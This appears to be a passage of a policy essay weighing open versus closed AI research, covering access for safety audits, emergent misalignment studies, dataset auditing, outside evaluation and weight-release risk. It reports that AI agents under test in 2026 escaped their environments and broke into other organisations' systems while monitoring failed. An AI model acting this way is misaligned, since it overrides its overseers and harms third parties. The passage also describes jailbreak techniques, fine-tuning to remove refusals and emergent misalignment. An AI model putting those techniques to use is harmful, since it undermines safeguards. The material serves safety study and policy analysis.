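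In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is some evidence against Bostrom's concern that forced sharing would discourage invention. It is weaker evidence about companies, because this was an academic field. In the 2008 version, 97.5 percent of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution.

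### How long rediscovery would have taken

Nobody seems to have measured how long it typically takes other AI researchers to work out an unpublished method. Individual cases suggest that it can be quick. Several labs matched OpenAI's o1 within months, although OpenAI had kept its method secret, and a technique similar to residual connections appeared before Microsoft's version did.

Barnett's figures help show which methods other people had enough compute to find. The published experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which many universities could have managed. The experiments behind Chinchilla took about 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much and a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Only a few companies could have repeated them. About half the innovations on the list needed no more compute than GPT-2 did. These figures leave out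 failed attempts, so each discovery took more compute than they show.

On cost alone, then, publishing the Transformer may have saved the field less time than its enormous effect suggests, while publishing Chinchilla may have given smaller labs a result they could not have found themselves. Cost isn't the only obstacle, because, as Josephson points out, some valuable methods do nothing for small models. A small lab might discover such a method and discard it. Sharing the memory of the attention calculation, for example, looked pointless when Google introduced it in 2019 and became important once models had grown.

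The argument from rediscovery is also weaker for a series of inventions than for one. Five labs might each invent one method, with each method building on the one before. If each method takes six months to leak or be rediscovered, instead of being published immediately, the fifth arrives two years late, even though each of the four handovers adds only six months. A single lab capable of all five inventions would avoid this delay.

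The Transformer drew on several labs' published work. Today a handful of companies run most of the large experiments, and each can take several steps toward a new method without help from the others. Secrecy between them probably delays each new method less than it would have in 2014, though they may waste a great deal of money making the same discoveries.

### Invention, catching up and the weight of compute

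Methods mattered at the frontier even though compute grew 5,000-fold, because the gain from extra compute depends on the method. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, LSTMs would have needed about a 140,000-fold increase in compute to cut avoidable loss by the same proportion as a 5,000-fold increase does for Transformers. Without the Transformer, companies might never have found so many chips worth buying. If publication brought the Transformer into wide use even a year earlier, some of the growth in compute was also due to openness. Neither study can separate the effects of openness and compute, because both take the amount of compute as given.

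The case that sharing sped up invention is therefore strongest for the years when the parts of a breakthrough were scattered among many labs. The mouse experiment also suggests this, since much of the benefit there came from newcomers who tried something different. Nobody has estimated the speedup for AI as a whole, and any estimate would depend on a guess about how long rediscovery takes.

Suppose a lab that is trying to catch up learns every new method six months late, about as long as DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers. If the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the lab needs about 1.6 times as much compute to match a rival that is up to date. That would hurt a lab that is short of chips, but it is small compared with the tenfold differences in compute between leading American companies and some Chinese ones.

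Releasing weights helps followers much more. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard were built from 211 base models. Most developers of the derived models could not have trained anything comparable from scratch. Their work spread existing abilities and improved small models, but the best scores came from the companies with the most compute.

Recent sharing seems to have mattered less at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the whole 7.5-fold shared gain equals about 15 months of growth in compute, and publication accounted for only some of that gain. A leading company benefits from openness mainly when others publish something it missed, as DeepSeek may have done by publishing GRPO.

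## What openness did for safety research and outside review

Bostrom expected outsiders to contribute more to safety than to performance. Whether openness has helped in this way depends on what outsiders found using material developers shared, and on what they couldn't check for lack of access. The label "open" is a poor guide to either, because different kinds of safety work need different parts of a system.

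### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and sees its outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the tester also has the weights, can watch the model's internal activity and can fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access, but often very little outside-the-box access.

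| Safety work | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Trying prompts and running standard tests | the public service |
| Checking whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | a fine-tuning service |
| Calculating the inputs most likely to make a model fail | the weights, or tools that run on them |
| Studying a model's internal activity | the weights, or tools that run on them |
| Searching for harmful training material | the training data |
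| Judging how a developer dealt with known problems | internal documents |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens makes a model drop its refusals. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, far too many to try. A tester with the weights can estimate how each small change to the input would affect the output, and choose promising ones. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, so a person typing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

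Some of these strings also work on models whose weights are private. Casper and colleagues write that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Open weights have therefore helped outsiders find flaws in closed models too, although criminals can use the same method.

The weights also let a tester look inside the model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. The auditor can collect examples by asking questions but can't try every possible conversation. With the weights, the auditor can record the model's internal activity in many conversations and train a simple program to predict from it whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't do this reliably, the model probably has no internal record of the user's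 politics to adapt to. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a set of sample answers, though they warn that such methods are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they work on models of any design, measure how the system will behave in practice, and carry less risk of leaks. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. That is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues found, so the dispute is mainly about how much access to demand by default.

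An auditor can study the weights without owning a copy. Casper and colleagues describe tools that would run an auditor's tests on the developer's servers, and secure rooms where auditors could work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Contracts and laws can punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think auditors may be less of a risk than employees, because AI companies keep trying to hire each other's researchers.

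Such arrangements could provide much of what open weights do. But unless a law required them, they would depend on the developer's goodwill, as would the alternatives to open release that Seger and colleagues proposed.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Outsiders working on a closed model made one of the most discussed safety findings of 2025. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying how much language models can report about themselves. They adapted an existing data set to get 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these pairs. The data did not label the code as flawed.

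The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers had intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

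The rate depends heavily on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for producing interesting behavior, but only about 6 percent of the time on a larger set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect of fine-tuning less often, and the smaller GPT-4o mini hardly showed it at all.

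This discovery depended on OpenAI letting paying customers fine-tune GPT-4o, whose weights are private, and on a data set that other researchers had shared. It required more access than a service that only answers questions would give, but it didn't require open weights.

Explaining the effect took deeper access, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had because they worked at OpenAI. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

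They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They added each of these to the normal model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment, and found the ten that controlled the behavior most strongly. The most important one was associated with toxic characters in the training text. Adding it made normal GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. In one case, further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

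Outsiders could not have done this to GPT-4o, but they could try it on other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open-weight models. By adding single features, they got misaligned answers from previously well-behaved models up to 62 percent of the time. They also searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Their results show that much the same explanation OpenAI gave for GPT-4o holds in other models, and suggest where the features come from.

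### How common is the effect?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used open weights to check how general the finding was. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards a little. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model graded the results from 0 to 10. One sentence to complete was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

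The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse than its secure copy, and a version of Qwen with 235 billion weights, which scored about one point worse. Three others showed it in only one run.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved a copy of each open model every few training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared, so stopping there would have avoided it. They couldn't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they used a much lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights at each step. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

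They conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long and that larger models are more susceptible. The second conclusion is uncertain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models that November and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Developers can avoid the effect only if they know to look for it, and people now know to look because of the original experiment.

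If Betley's group had tried only a few small open models, they might have missed the effect. But with only GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI could have studied its cause, and researchers might have assumed that every model was equally vulnerable. Open weights don't guarantee that researchers can run a model themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned two large Qwen models through a service called Tinker, much as it fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's.

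### Abuse images in an open data set

Open data made it possible to discover child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had noticed suspicious keywords in a public data set tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in September 2023.

LAION-5B lists more than five billion images, too many for anyone to look through, and the Stanford researchers did not view any abuse images. They mainly used programs such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such material, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on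 Child Abuse*.

The researchers found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. That is less than one suspected image per million, so a random check of 10,000 images would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding any. The true number may be higher, because fingerprints miss abuse images that nobody has reported before.

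Researchers needed the list of training images to find out whether Stable Diffusion had learned from abusive pictures. Its weights could not have shown this, because a model that produces such a picture may have learned from others like it or may have combined things it learned from legal ones.

LAION withdrew the data set in December 2023 and released it again the following year with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports. But people had already copied the original list of links and trained models on it. The Stanford researchers note that open data sets are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the pictures.

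The list had also been public for more than a year before anyone made this check, although LAION said it had strict filters. Open data makes an audit possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do one. Outsiders can't audit a private data set at all, so they have no way to know whether other companies' image generators trained on similar material or whether those companies filtered it out better than LAION did.

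### GLM-5.2 and the limits of open weights

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of mid-2026, received a lot of outside attention. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, finished assessing it on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Testers could do this without Zhipu's help or consent.

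Outside testing of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave discouraging results. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the model tasks that involved hacking or biology with possible military uses, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that test. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2, which would explain which dangers the company tests for and what it would do about them. These findings come from The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

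Openness made GLM-5.2 easy to examine but didn't make Zhipu careful. Closed models have serious flaws too. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request to xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Zhipu, xAI and Google can fix their models for every user.

Weak safeguards can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that what stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

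Zhipu was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It trained the model to find security flaws and gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This keeps the model away from criminals but also prevents the kind of independent testing that GLM-5.2 received. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed only two American models on ExploitBench, the test built from real browser flaws.

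### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 items, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data, and give a point for each adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025.

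Some of the fall may come from changes to the test, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the items in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

Open developers scored higher than closed ones on average, but their scores were sharply split. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged 30. Those three were in a middle group that also included Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and averaged 36. Whether a company releases its weights is therefore a poor guide to whether it will explain how it made them.

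All 13 companies were least open about training data, compute, and how people use their models after release. Most companies published safety test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it can solve the problems or because the answers were in its training data.

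### How much more insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that the information gained by joining a leading AI company would be as useful for making AI safer as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. The employees Shlegeris asked gave similar answers.

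The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is largest in safety itself. Outsiders know very little about how companies train a model's character, how they combine safety training with training for skills, or which problems come up along the way. Some employees told Shlegeris that such information had moderately changed their view of the risks. Knowledge of unreleased models matters less because companies now release them quickly. In the past, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work that led to o1 secret for ten months. Shlegeris thinks knowledge of secret algorithms matters least, because most of what people know about misaligned behavior doesn't depend on algorithmic details.

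This estimate comes from one person, Shlegeris, who regularly talks to employees of these companies. A university researcher without such contacts probably misses much more. Shlegeris also expects the gap to widen if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a company with a secure lead would be under less pressure to release its models.

An average can also hide important single events. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

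Outsiders can notice an attack when they are its victims. Hugging Face itself disclosed in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it could not examine the test that the agent had escaped from. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for that test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An outsider who tests the public version of a model would miss problems that arise only in that internal use.

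### When rival companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results on the same day. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public service, with some outer safeguards relaxed. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions meant to provoke invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented facts more often.

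In one test, Opus 4 had to guard a password. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the user's request as a trick and decided to return nothing, but in its reply it explained this decision and quoted the password. A tester who saw only the reply might have concluded that the model had fallen for the trick and tried to fix the wrong thing.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

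The exercise let each company apply tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. But the models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release, and OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company could look inside the other's models, and OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models much better.

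### Who decides what evaluators publish

Companies also give outside groups access to models before release, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI should also give independent evaluators access to a model's internal activity and to versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommended. But a company can skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

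In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed that evaluators work inside the companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone who evaluates one company from working at another at the same time.

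Companies have reason to fear that outside review will expose their secrets, but those secrets are often also evidence about safety. Suppose an evaluator learns that a company left out part of its safety training because that part made the model worse at programming. The details of that training are valuable to a competitor, and the public can't judge the model without them. If the company decides what counts as a secret, it can remove the most damaging part of the report and still claim that it didn't change the conclusions.

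In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

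METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used a compromise for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they couldn't edit its public conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement where it can't show the evidence.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

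Government testers don't depend on the companies for money, but their access to models and their independence aren't guaranteed. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's testing centre had begun to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

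### What three state laws require

Three American states require some disclosure. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also report to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Shlegeris cites this rule as a weak form of the openness he would like.

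New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

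The California and Illinois rules address two of the gaps Holz and Chan describe, because a state office will hear about models the public can't use, and an outsider will check the largest companies' work. But California's quarterly reports go to the state, not researchers, and companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. California also counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

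None of the three laws requires a company to release its weights or training data, or to let independent researchers study them. A researcher who suspected that a private data set contained abuse images would still have no right to search it, and only OpenAI could look for the toxic persona inside GPT-4o.

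## What a return to open research would cost

A leading company returning to openness would face three decisions, and could make any of them without the others. It could publish the methods behind its best models, release the models' weights, or share what it learns about safety and let more outsiders examine its models. Delangue writes about these as if they were one decision.

| Choice | Who pays | Who gains | Can the company undo it? |
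|---|---|---|---|
| Publish frontier methods | the inventor; everyone, if dangerous AI arrives before people are ready | rivals with enough compute; university researchers | no, but it can stop publishing new ones |
| Release frontier weights | the developer, in lost sales; victims of misuse | businesses, researchers and defenders who can run the model; criminals | no |
| Share safety findings and widen researchers' access | the developer, in staff time, embarrassment and some secrets | other developers, users and the public | it can withdraw access but not findings |

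### Publishing frontier methods

The company that invents a method would bear the most direct cost. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a rival that learns every method six months late would have to spend about $16 billion on compute to match a company that spends $10 billion. Immediate publication would eliminate this advantage, although the company would have lost part of it anyway as departing staff shared its methods and rivals discovered them independently.

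Publication also saves money. Suppose three labs each spend $1 billion finding out that the same promising idea doesn't work. If the first had published its failure, the other two could have saved $2 billion between them. Secrecy may waste the most money when it hides failures, because rivals can at least see from a new product that something worked.

But cheaper progress is usually faster, which leaves less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. Bostrom expected this effect to be modest, and worried more that open labs would be so evenly matched that none could pause without falling behind.

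Secrecy also concentrates power. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful AI to a few companies. Publishing methods would only partly reduce those companies' control, because the most important methods so far have helped most where compute was plentiful.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that releasing weights has the same limitation. Serving a large model to many people takes chips and engineers, and companies keep the user data that helps them improve the next version. Closed labs can also use open projects' free tools and tests without giving anything back. Tan and colleagues, some of whom belong to the Public AI Network, want public money for computing, data and the upkeep of open models, so taxpayers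 would bear part of the cost of a return to open research.

### A model in which sharing ends the race

The economist Li Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about racing. In the model Gan published in November 2026, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that shared every finding at once would have no reason left to race.

The model begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time for safety work, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

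Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent, which nobody has measured, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. Waiting costs it about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff: 0.25 percent because the money arrives later, and 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but only a third of the danger comes from this lab's research. It therefore achieves only a third of what a month's delay by all three labs would. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The lab will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or 0.0825. In general,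 racing labs stop slowing down when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is how much H falls if all the labs delay by a month, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

If the three labs decided together, they would ignore the prize, because one of them would win it at any pace. They would accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r, a threshold 33 times lower. They would then take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

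Suppose that every lab publishes its findings immediately. All three then advance together, so no lab can get ahead by working harder. One lab's extra research brings the shared finishing date forward by a third as much as the same effort by all three would, and adds a third as much danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same factor, the threshold falls to r. Each lab, acting only in its own interest, chooses the pace that the three would have agreed on.

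Bostrom had described the same mechanism as a possible drawback of openness, since a company that can't keep the reward for an invention has less reason to invest in it. Gan treats the lost investment as a benefit because, in this model, the danger is great and falls over time. The labs in the model cut research to 0.06 percent of their compute, almost stopping it. The model leaves out what patients and other users would lose by waiting years longer for better AI.

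The result also depends on the labs finishing at the same time once they share their findings. Bostrom assumed that labs with the same algorithms would still compete on compute and data, so they would still have a reason to race.

Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of the ideal: it comes late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read it too. Even a short delay matters in the model, where each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's would multiply the odds by about 1.57 and raise the lab's chance of beating two equally matched rivals from 33 to 44 percent.

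Gan doesn't calculate what happens if only one lab publishes, but that lab would give away its findings without learning anyone else's. In a related result, if one lab alone nearly stops its research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent. The argument for sharing as a way to slow research is therefore an argument for an agreement that binds every serious competitor, including those abroad.

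### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

A company that releases a model's weights has to judge the model by what other people could turn it into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues played the part of a skilled attacker (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker could spend more than a million dollars on computing and could fine-tune an existing model but not train one like gpt-oss from scratch.

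They first used extra reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left it about as capable as before. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking, using puzzles from security competitions.

The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

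The hacking practice barely helped. The original model had not refused these tasks, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions. It based the second answer on the fact that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests.

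The comparison may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training. But they used small training sets and did not put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient attacker might get further and, because a release is permanent, can also use techniques developed after 2025.

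Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since small increases can add up. Open models such as Kimi K3 have since become much better at hacking. A company that asked OpenAI's two questions about a frontier model today could easily get different answers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out of the weights. They removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. In a milder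 version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

The tests used fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not noticeably hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

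That is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. Their own text came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its data sets and tests.

A filtered model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them, for instance through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied facts together. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abuse. Mild filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did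 about as well in biology as a similar model trained on the full amount.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go further in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Their model, which had about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.1 million. The larger figure is about 20 times the smaller, but it is still only about 0.01% of what the model trained on. Their model also got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

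This protection therefore also burdens people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons. A vaccine researcher who downloads a model with no virology in it would have to put the virology back or use another model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers some encouragement. It found that removing viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models affected larger models more and made their lost skills harder to restore. But it still describes the robust protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

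### Whom withholding delays

If a company keeps a model's weights private, people who want a similar model can wait for a competitor to release one, steal the weights, distil the model or build their own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who finds such a substitute first. If skilled attackers usually do, withholding the weights delays defenders more than the people it is meant to stop.

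Commey's model gives each group a constant yearly rate λ of finding an adequate substitute. After t years, the chance that a member of the group still has none is e^(−λt). Immediate release helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting, so it adds that fraction of the model's full usefulness to the group. With the rates in Commey's main example, the result after one year is:

| Group | Assumed rate per year | Has a substitute anyway | What release adds |
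|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | e^(−0.95) = 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | e^(−0.70) = 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | close to 0 | almost nobody | nearly 1 |

Releasing a model's weights helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but the people it helps most are those who would never have bothered to find a substitute, such as an angry teenager who couldn't steal a company's weights but can download a file.

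Commey assumed these rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and different rates can reverse the result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders. The table also treats the model as equally useful to everyone, but an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to check for all of them. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, but the rates can't be estimated from that lag because it measures the time between releases, not how soon a particular group can put a model to use.

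Commey then compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders early access before a general release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with almost no safeguards. Skilled users can remove safeguards, but they may still deter casual misusers. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, control came out best in 32 percent of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards.

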